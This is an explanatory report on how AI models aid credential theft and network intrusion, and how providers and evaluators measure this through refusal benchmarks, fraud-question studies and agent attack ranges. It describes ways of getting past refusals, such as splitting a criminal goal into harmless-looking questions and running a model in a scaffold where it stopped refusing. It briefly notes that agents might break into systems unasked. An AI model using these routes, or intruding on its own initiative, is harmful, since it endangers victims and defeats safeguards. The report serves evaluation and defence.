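# AI models as tools for credential theft and system compromise: what misuse evaluations find and how providers limit it

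## Stolen credentials, break-ins and what counts as AI uplift

People who break into computer systems now use general-purpose AI models to help them. Some ask for advice, while others have the model write their tools, or connect it to tools and let it carry out the attack. Researchers and AI companies test models and keep records to find out how much difference this makes, and the companies use the results to decide what a model should refuse, which users can get more help, and which accounts to close. The evidence is hard to understand without some older ideas from computer security (what a thief gains from a password, how an intrusion unfolds) and a clear definition of "uplift", the difference AI makes to an attacker compared with the same attacker using other available tools.

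### What a credential is and why thieves want one

A credential is anything that proves to a system who is asking for access, such as a password. When someone logs in, the website gives their browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps them logged in so they don't have to enter the password again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can use the site as that user without learning the password. They don't need a code from the user's phone either, because the real user already entered it when logging in.

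Programs need credentials too. An API key is a string that a program sends to a service to show that it is allowed to use it, and a certificate is a file used to cryptographically verify the identity of a device or user. Companies also create service accounts, or machine accounts, for software that runs unattended, such as backups. Because no person uses these accounts day to day, there is no user to notice a strange login. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, advises paying special attention to these accounts because AI agents will probably run on them.

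A thief who steals an account's credentials gains its identity and all its permissions, which is how MITRE's *Credential Access* (2018) describes the goal. (MITRE is an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour.) The thief is also harder to spot, since a login with a valid password looks like any other login.

All this has produced a trade in stolen credentials. Infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and tokens from infected devices, supply brokers, who package and sell them. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, can then buy access and concentrate on the rest of the attack. For half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, the leak came within 95 days before the attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

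Credential abuse is still the most common method found in breaches, though it is no longer the most common way in. Verizon analysed more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025 and found credential abuse at some point in 39% of them. Intruders who get in another way, such as through an unpatched server, still look for passwords. Credential abuse was the first step investigators could identify in only 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier, while software vulnerabilities accounted for 31%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that credentials did not rank first as a way in. Part of the drop occurred because Verizon began to count pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim with an invented story, as a separate way in. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

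### From one credential to a whole system

One stolen credential can give an intruder access to many systems, because systems store credentials for other systems. A developer's laptop holds saved logins, one of which may unlock a source code repository where somebody left a cloud key years ago. That key may belong to a service account with far more rights than it needs. From there the intruder can create new accounts, so changing the first password no longer keeps them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the developer of the Claude models on misuse it had disrupted, describes intruders who used Claude and started with one token stolen from a developer. About three hours later, they held administrator rights over everything the victim ran in the cloud.

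Ordinary neglect makes such chains longer. In one set of cloud data that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account on their cloud infrastructure without multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity that a password thief usually lacks. In another set, covering companies' outside suppliers, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained unfixed after almost eight months.

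Credentials compromised at one company can also give attackers access to other companies' data. Verizon gives the example of a campaign against Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce. Customers had authorised the add-on to act for them inside Salesforce, and it held tokens that proved this. Attackers compromised the tokens at the vendor and used them to take customers' data out of Salesforce without needing any customer's password.

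### The stages of an intrusion

Security teams describe break-ins by the attacker's goal at each stage. During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning, such as who works at the company and which of its machines face the internet. Initial access is the first foothold in the network, gained through a software flaw, a deceived employee or a bought password. Credential access means stealing more account names, passwords and tokens, often from the machine the attacker just took over. Privilege escalation means going from an ordinary user's permissions to higher ones, ideally an administrator's. Lateral movement means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same network. Exfiltration is the theft of the data.

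These names come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that MITRE compiles from attacks observed in the real world. Tactics are an attacker's goals, and techniques are ways of reaching them. For example, credential access is a tactic, and guessing passwords is one technique for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the October 2026 version. Studies from earlier in the year use 14 tactics because MITRE did not split defence evasion into hiding from defenders and disabling their equipment until April.

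Attackers do not have to follow the stages in order. O'Reilly's *The Adversary's Modus Operandi* explains that ATT&CK prescribes no sequence and that attackers vary theirs with the target and with their own skills and resources. An attacker who buys a working administrator password skips several stages at once. Another may steal credentials and move laterally a dozen times before finding anything worth taking.

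ATT&CK lets people with very different evidence of AI misuse count the same things. An investigator called in after a breach and an AI company reading the logs of a banned account can both record "lateral movement" and mean the same act. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. All 13,873 observations fitted existing categories, but none of the categories covered a model that links the stages together and chooses the next step without human direction. The classification therefore showed which acts took place, but not whether a person or a machine was directing them. MITRE's October version adds techniques that involve AI, so the gap may be narrowing.

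### Adviser, tool-writer and agent

Who directs the attack depends largely on the model's role. A model acting as an adviser explains what an error message means, for example, or which of two systems an intruder would find more useful. The person still has to understand the answer, act on it and notice when it is wrong. A model acting as a tool-writer produces software that the person then runs. The person no longer needs to program, but still has to get the software working on a real target, where little is set up as textbooks describe.

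When a model works as an agent, a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, lets it repeatedly run a command, read the result and choose the next step. The human may do little more than name the target and review the results. Guru and colleagues expect scaffold quality to matter more and more in separating the most dangerous users from the rest, because investigators learn less from the techniques people ask for as everyone comes to ask for the same ones.

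A single model can fill all three roles, but a finding about one role does not apply to the others. *CyScenarioBench*, a draft paper from Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, notes that models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. A test of single tasks can therefore overstate what an agent would achieve alone, and can also understate the danger if a competent person is available to link the tasks.

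An agent that breaks into systems without being asked to is a different problem from a person misusing an agent, because the fault lies in the model's own conduct rather than in a user's intentions.

### Uplift as a counterfactual

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Measuring uplift therefore means estimating how much harm the same attacker would have done to the same target using a search engine, existing hacking tools and perhaps help from a friend who knows more. A model can give a correct, detailed and harmful answer and still provide almost no uplift if the attacker would have found the same information in ten minutes.

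When Verizon looked at the malware and tools that attackers had developed with AI help, it found that most used well-known techniques. In the median case, 55 known pieces of malware already did the same job, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. On this evidence, AI has mostly helped people make things that already existed, which counts against the idea that models give attackers new abilities. It doesn't settle how much uplift models give, because existing malware is of limited use to someone who can't find it, adapt it or make it run.

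It matters which kind of uplift one is looking for. AI may raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, cut the time it takes, let one attacker make more attempts, or make attacks possible for people who could not have tried before. These are uplift in success, speed, scale and reach, respectively.

Success looks like the simplest of them, but even there the arithmetic can mislead. Take an invented example. Without AI, beginners succeed in 10% of their attempts at some break-in, and with AI in 25%. Practised intruders go from 40% to 55%. If *p₀* is the success rate without AI and *p₁* the rate with it, there are two obvious ways to state the uplift:

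| Invented example | *p₀* | *p₁* | Difference, *p₁ − p₀* | Ratio, *p₁ / p₀* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Practised intruders | 40% | 55% | 15 points | about 1.4 |

Measured by the difference in success rates, AI helped both groups equally, adding fifteen victims per hundred attempts. Measured by the ratio, it helped the beginners far more. Comparing failure rates reverses the order, since the beginners' failures fell by a sixth (from 90% to 75%) and the practised group's by a quarter (from 60% to 45%). All of these figures are correct, but a headline with only "2.5 times" omits the beginners' starting success rate of 10%, and readers need both that rate and the final 25% to understand the change.

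The other kinds of uplift also affect the number of successful break-ins, which is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the success rate. Suppose AI left the beginners' success rate at 10% but let each of them make five attempts in the time that one used to take. They would break into five times as many systems, but a test of success per attempt would show no uplift. Reach changes the number of attackers. For people who could not have mounted the attack unaided, *p₀* is zero, so the ratio is undefined however much AI helps them.

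Speed matters because defenders are closing vulnerabilities while attackers prepare. Verizon tracked how quickly organisations closed vulnerabilities that criminals were known to be exploiting. A week after detection, 60% to 70% were still open; after four weeks, in 2025, 35% were. If attackers start preparing at the time of detection, those who need one week instead of four will find nearly twice as many vulnerabilities still open, even if they are no more skilled.

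Which kind of uplift dominates probably depends on who is attacking. Irregular suggests that people with almost no technical knowledge hand planning and troubleshooting over to the model, and so become able to do something they could not do before. Junior practitioners fill gaps in their expertise and work faster, experts get through more work, and state teams gain scale by building models into their existing operations. Irregular offers this as a framework rather than a measured result, but the difference between helping existing attackers and creating new ones matters to defenders. Speeding up capable intruders adds to a problem defenders already have, while creating new intruders makes the old estimates of who might attack a small hospital or a school unreliable.

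Uplift can be measured against more than one baseline. Anthropic's definition compares having AI with having no AI. A provider deciding whether its own model should refuse a request faces the narrower question of how much that model adds to what is already available. An attacker it refuses may get the same help from a competitor's model or from one that anyone can download, so a single model may add little uplift even if AI as a whole gives a lot.

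Investigators of real attacks cannot observe the baseline, which is how the same attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic writes that lone operators in its cases ran campaigns that a year earlier would have taken many skilled people. Its analysts studied those campaigns closely and their judgement deserves weight, but they saw only attackers who had AI. The baseline has to come from trials in which some people work with a model and others work without one.

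### Dual use

Providers cannot decide what to refuse from measured uplift to attackers alone, because much security work is dual use, meaning that it serves defenders as well as attackers. For example, a security engineer might ask a model to list every password and key left in a company's source code so that the company can cancel the exposed keys before anyone finds them. A thief who has copied the code might ask for the same list in order to use the passwords and keys. Both can word the request identically, attach the same files and receive the same list.

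The engineer and the thief differ in whether the company gave permission and what they do with the list afterwards, and the request shows neither. The thief can claim to be the engineer, and a busy engineer may not explain the request at all. Refusing the engineer deprives the company of a useful check, but answering the thief may let its data be stolen. To help one and stop the other, a provider needs information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is or what the same account was doing last week.

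## Testing whether a model refuses or helps

A thief and a security engineer can send a model the same request, so its response affects both. The easiest way to learn how a model responds is a compliance test, in which testers send it a batch of such requests and judge the answers. These tests mostly examine models as advisers and tool-writers, because testers judge what the model produces without carrying out an attack.

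### How a compliance test works

A tester sends the model a set of harmful requests, and a grader judges the replies. HarmBench, one of the older sets, has 400 requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation, and chemical and biological harm. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* describes a version in which the tester sends each request unmodified and a classifier, a separate program that labels text, marks the reply safe or unsafe. The model's refusal rate is the share of harmful requests it turns down.

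A model that refused everything would score 100%, so testers also send legitimate requests and count how many the model wrongly refuses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes the test of the same name, which mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with similar-looking ones that are dangerous. Scale Labs' FORTRESS test pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. Scale Labs writes a separate marking scheme for each prompt and has a panel of models apply it, which it considers more reliable than searching replies for keywords. Stanford's lab lists both HarmBench and XSTest as saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

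The same model can have different refusal rates depending on how people use it. A product built on the model may add a system prompt (standing instructions from the provider) and classifiers that block some requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through its programming interface with no system prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched an independent safety index on 1 December, tries to reproduce the conditions a motivated attacker would face. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without classifiers, since an attacker would have no reason to install any.

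Meta's CyberSecEval series was an early test set purely about computer security, and part of it sorts requests for help by ATT&CK category. For the third version, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta also had 62 employees attempt hacking exercises with and without its Llama 3 model. Artificial Analysis later adapted the series for one of the five evaluations in its index.

### An answer can comply and be useless

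For *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 prompts that each ask for help with one small job and name the operating system, tool or programming language, as a working attacker would. The prompts cover eight ATT&CK tactics, including credential access. The three models they tested complied at high rates but were only moderately accurate on complex tasks, according to *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026).

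A refusal rate does not measure whether a model's answers work. In a hypothetical test of 100 harmful requests, Model A refuses 90 and gives usable answers to the other ten. Model B refuses only 40, but errors make 54 of its 60 answers useless. Model A's refusal rate is 50 points higher, yet it gives attackers ten working answers, while Model B gives them six. If the developer made Model B more accurate without changing its refusals, it would become more dangerous while its refusal rate stayed at 40%.

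### Twelve questions about fraud

Mai and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute directly graded how useful models' answers were. With police and policy experts, they chose three crimes to test: romance scams, CEO impersonation, and identity theft, which can include taking over someone's accounts. Each conversation had twelve fixed questions, two for each of six stages from planning to scaling up. The researchers wrote one version of the questions that stated the criminal purpose and another that asked for the same information but made each part look harmless. They put the questions to fourteen models and collected 20,088 graded results.

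The grader was itself a model, GPT-4.1, and it gave each answer two marks from 1 to 6. Actionability measures how close the answer comes to something an attacker could use immediately. Information access measures how far it goes beyond what a web search would turn up. (The shares for a mark of 3 follow by subtraction.)

| Mark | Actionability | Share | Information access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
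| 1–2 | Refusal, or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal, or what a basic search gives | 67.5% |
| 3 | A tailored draft that still needs work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material, up to tools that need little human direction | 5.6% | Detailed guidance with troubleshooting, up to predictions of future developments | 7.5% |

The 88.5% includes answers in which the model complied but offered only generalities, so it is not a refusal rate. The models also informed the questioner more often than they provided something usable. About a third of answers improved on what a web search was estimated to provide, but only about a ninth went as far as a tailored draft.

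Two of the fourteen models were "uncensored" open-weight models, retrained to remove their safety guardrails. They scored 4 or more on actionability in 22.5% of answers, four times the overall share. When the questions hid their purpose, one of them, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, had a predicted average actionability score of 3.26, against 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so its high score probably reflects willingness to help more than skill.

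The 88.5% is an average over the models and questions in the study, so it doesn't measure the chance that a determined criminal gets nothing useful. More than half of the configurations were versions of Claude, many of them the same model with a different allowance for reasoning. Half of the questions stated a criminal purpose outright, which a real fraudster has little reason to keep doing after the first refusal.

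Concealing the goal by splitting it into harmless-looking parts raised compliance in every model, by an average of 0.86 marks for actionability and 1.20 for information access. Both versions of a conversation went through the same stages, so the difference came from concealing the purpose, not from asking in pieces. The gap was widest for identity theft, which had the more technical questions. Its average for actionability was 1.17 when the purpose was stated, close to the score for refusing every time, and 1.89 when it was hidden. For information access, the averages were 1.25 and 2.39. Whether the questioner appeared to be a lone amateur or part of an organised technical group made much less difference.

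These results fit the dual-use problem, since a thief who hides their purpose asks a question that an engineer might also ask. But the typical answer to a disguised question about identity theft was generic or no better than somewhat organised research.

The information access marks are the weaker half of the evidence because experts compared the answers with what they thought, from experience, a web search would find. Nobody ran the searches, and the results might have been better or worse than the experts assumed.

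### Working code for beginners

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports a less reassuring result from a different kind of task. Script kiddies are opportunistic, low-skill attackers. The researchers built eight realistic tasks for such attackers, covering five ATT&CK tactics, and split each task into harmless-looking steps. Experts checked that the steps were feasible. The researchers then tested ten models from four families, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on these steps.

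The models rarely refused a step, even when they recognised safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most produced functionally complete code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini wrote the code closest to ready for use. The researchers also gave the eight tasks to novices, who on average got further with the models' code than with the internet alone.

The two teams tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the British study. Che and colleagues used harmless-looking steps, and Mai and colleagues also found models more helpful under that condition. Che and colleagues also asked for code, and a short program that works can save a beginner a lot of trouble even if every technique in it is old. Advice on running a romance scam is useful only if it improves on what has already been written about them. None of the three models that Che and colleagues singled out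 was among the British team's fourteen, so differences between models may explain some of the gap in results.

The result may overstate how much models would help a beginner, because the researchers did part of the attacker's work. They knew how each attack fitted together and could divide it into sensible steps, while a beginner may not know what to ask for next. The refusal results show that models will write the pieces for someone who already has the plan. Measuring how often they also supply the plan would require a separate test.

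### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own compliance results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, covers tests of the model as an agent that writes code and operates a computer, without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often.

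In security tests in Claude Code, its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. This is what we would expect if a model often cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. Training could make such a model more or less willing to help, but either change would affect both legitimate and malicious users.

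Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so most people who bring a security task to Opus 5.5 will not get its answer. The low refusal rate matters if somebody gets past the safeguards, or for the verified professionals to whom Anthropic plans to give broader access, but it is weak evidence of what an ordinary account can obtain.

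The same gap affects the count of false refusals. Opus 5.5 rarely refused benign requests on Anthropic's standard evaluations. But Anthropic has temporarily given its cyber safeguards a wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) while it works to reduce the classifiers' false positives. If a classifier blocks an engineer's benign request, the engineer gets no help even though the model didn't refuse.

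OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI's main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. A model can pass without refusing by giving the permitted part of an answer. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations in which its existing models had fallen short, because older tests had become too easy. The error rates therefore do not represent ordinary use.

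OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations and that Sol refused 59%. Such comparisons can exaggerate the newer model's improvement. For the fixed jailbreak set in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that attacking models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, and it expected the earlier models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

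OpenAI also publishes a score that counts answering as success, using requests for sensitive work such as bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for general users. It completed only 2.0% with system-level safeguards removed for approved defenders, so the refusals came almost entirely from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security work, completed 95%. The extra training improved the model's skill as well as its willingness, but the jump is so large that a low completion rate is poor evidence that a model is unable to help.

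In these tests the developer sets the policy, chooses the requests and decides which results to publish. It also has a commercial interest in a model that looks both safe and useful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release, but the refusal results above are Anthropic's own. Artificial Analysis independently compares models across developers, but its index is limited for now to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It therefore largely avoids the dual-use requests on which a developer's judgement matters most.

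### From scores to real harm

Graders make mistakes. In the British study, GPT-4.1's marks for actionability agreed with human experts' marks at 0.72, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while the experts agreed with one another at 0.85. For information access, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another (0.79 against 0.76). Such errors matter most when usable answers are rare. If 5% of answers are usable, a grader that catches 90% of them but also passes 3% of the useless ones will report about seven usable answers per hundred, and nearly four in ten of those will be false alarms. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that some of their high marks may be grader errors.

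A model can also give different answers to the same question. In one case from the British study, a reasoning model refused a question because the conversation so far suggested malicious intent, but supplied technical details in another run. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, lists this variation among its sources of "substantial uncertainty", along with errors by the grading models. The benchmark uses artificial single prompts and does not test sustained interaction, whereas real users can try again after a refusal.

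A model that refuses most harmful requests can still be a poor defence against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 8.5%, the share that Astra failed to refuse, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 59%. Attempts by one person are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next, and production classifiers would stop some of them. But an attacker can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work. OpenAI tests for this with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt.

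Mai and colleagues tried only basic jailbreaks, which had no detectable effect, and they expect more sophisticated ones to extract more. Their results are therefore a lower bound, subject to grading errors, on what a skilled questioner could get from those models. The results don't establish a minimum level of harm, because someone would still have to use the answer on a victim and might have found the same material elsewhere. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how today's models would respond.

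Scores for text replies are even less informative about agents. A beginner may be unable to fix a mistake in a chat answer, but an agent may find and correct it. An agent may also accept a task that looks harmless and take its first harmful action many steps later, which a test of single replies would miss. OpenAI therefore grades its agents' actions as well as their final responses. Such a test still measures only whether the agent goes along with the attack, and a willing agent may be unable to get into the target system.

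## Testing what a model can do on its own

Capability tests score a willing agent on how far it gets into a system. The agent attacks computers that the testers have set up for the purpose or, occasionally, a real network whose owner has agreed to the test.

### How a capability test works

Testers often switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal wouldn't show how skilled it is. They then put the model in a scaffold, often a simple one called ReAct, in which it writes out its reasoning before each action. They also give it a goal and a machine with standard security software. The attempt ends when the model reaches the goal or hits a limit, usually set in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

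An agent may try different ideas each time it attempts a task, so testers repeat the task, often five or ten times. Suppose the agent reaches the goal in 30% of attempts and completes two thirds of the steps on average. A tester could report either figure, or the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The 66% figure matters most if an attacker can fail without anyone noticing, while the 30% figure is the better guide if the first failure gets the attacker locked out.

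### Single challenges

The simplest targets are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). The agent has to exploit a weakness in one deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a web application. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so these tests avoid most of the grading errors that affect tests of written answers.

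In March 2025, Google DeepMind published an evaluation framework with 50 challenges. Its model Gemini 2.0 Flash solved fewer than a quarter of them. At the time, no model could complete any of the expert-level challenges used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

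Newer models succeed at nearly every task in many tests of this kind. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged a 100% success rate on two sets of separate tasks, one in simulated network attack and the other in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 94% and 85%, respectively. OpenAI claims that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, another exploitation test. When a model passes every task, the test cannot show whether it could do much harder tasks or only slightly harder ones.

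A model may also get a perfect score partly because its training data included published explanations of older vulnerabilities. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities could also be harder.

### How fast the scores have risen

AISI tracks progress across models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its "narrow" suite of self-contained challenges and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, meaning that it should succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

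In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would make it 2.8 times as long after a year. Its February 2026 estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, which would make it 5.9 times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether they marked a new one.

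The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, so it does not depend on any one of them. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software-engineering results of METR, a research non-profit. METR uses different tasks, so the fast pace is probably not just a result of AISI's choice of tasks.

However, the suite is now too easy for the newest models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The doubling times are therefore more useful for tracking progress up to early 2026 than for measuring what current models can do.

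### The Last Ones

A real intruder has to combine many skills, so testers also build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which completing one task makes the next possible. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The stages include reconnaissance, credential theft and lateral movement, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

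In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI then tested a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least as wide as three against six would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But the later checkpoint also completed 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. This makes a real improvement more likely.

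Small gains in reliability have a large effect over a long chain of steps. If an agent had the same independent chance *s* of completing each of the 32 steps, it would finish with probability *s*³². To finish 30% of the time, it would need an *s* of about 96.3%, and to finish 60% of the time, about 98.4%. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry, but a slightly more reliable model may still finish twice as often.

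The token budget also affects the result. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An agent may therefore fail only because it ran out of tokens.

Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to examine more closely the decisions an agent makes between the steps of an attack. Irregular studies real incidents and turns each into an attack tree, a map of the routes an attacker could take and what each step requires. It then builds a new environment around the tree and tests the agent on single tasks, one branch or a whole campaign. Testers record where the agent chose a bad branch, reached a dead end or acted as if it had access it had never gained. The environments include monitoring tools that react to an attack and simulated employees the agent may try to deceive.

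Because Irregular keeps the scenarios private, models cannot have memorised them, but outsiders also cannot check how hard or realistic they are. Even a long scenario may be shorter than a real attack. *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes Irregular's scoring method, notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months.

### A range without a planted route

The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it, so there is always a way through for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

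Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive research. Windows stores a password as a hash, which is a scrambled form of it, and the agent had to recover the hash for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short one other. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

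Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per solution for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

But a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore much better evidence of what these models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one.

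AISI also made credential theft easier by switching off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system, because it did not work well in the simulation. These runs don't show whether the models would still have succeeded with it on, or how much longer they would have taken.

Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Some of these would make a real network harder to attack, but forgotten systems and careless users often help intruders. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) believes the range may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

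Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This need not conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no standard meaning and Zero Energy lacked some defences that a well-protected company would have.

### Agents on a live network

Tests on live networks avoid the problem of artificial targets. The best-known example used Stanford University's computer science network, which had about 8,000 connected machines. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes how researchers from Stanford and the AI security company Gray Swan gave ten professional penetration testers ten hours to find and exploit vulnerabilities there. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission and report what they find. The researchers gave the same instructions to several existing agents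 and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built to run multiple AI agents at once.

ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its finds included servers that still had default passwords, which gave it administrative access. Whenever it found something promising, it assigned another agent to investigate. It sometimes ran eight investigations at once, while the human testers worked through theirs one at a time.

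The scaffold made a large difference. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, stopped after 17 minutes, while ARTEMIS was still submitting vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours. Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task immediately in Claude Code, but the researchers saw no refusals when they ran it in ARTEMIS. So a weak result may reflect the scaffold more than the model.

Jones argues that developers' assessments had missed this. Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included some with Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's high-level decisions into detailed network commands. Anthropic concluded that the models available then, which are now an older generation, could not yet substantially increase the number or scale of cyber-enabled catastrophes. AISI originally ran The Last Ones with a standard ReAct-style agent that had ordinary security software and some specialised tools.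 If it used the same set-up in April, Mythos Preview completed a whole network attack without a toolkit like Incalmo.

ARTEMIS's ranking is weaker evidence about theft. The agents and human testers all started with a student's login and scored by finding and documenting vulnerabilities. A thief needs only one good vulnerability but must use it to steal data, preferably without being detected. Jones calls the network hardened, but there were default passwords on its servers. Gray Swan also sells protection against AI attacks, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests underestimate those attacks.

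Over two weeks, AISI staff used models to look for misconfigurations in a copy of its own research platform used for testing changes, and they found and fixed several. The exercise gives some evidence that models can help find faults nobody planted, but it did not measure whether models can carry out attacks on their own, because people worked alongside them throughout.

### Keeping access and moving between machines

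An agent that finishes The Last Ones must have stolen credentials and moved through the network. The average of 22 steps is harder to interpret, because failed attempts may have stopped at those stages or at others. Zero Energy tested credential theft more directly, since a credential was the goal.

Lateral movement also tests an agent's memory and planning. According to Irregular, the agent has to track which credentials work on which machines, and decide when to move on and when to gain more control over its current machine. It also has to judge which moves might alert a defender.

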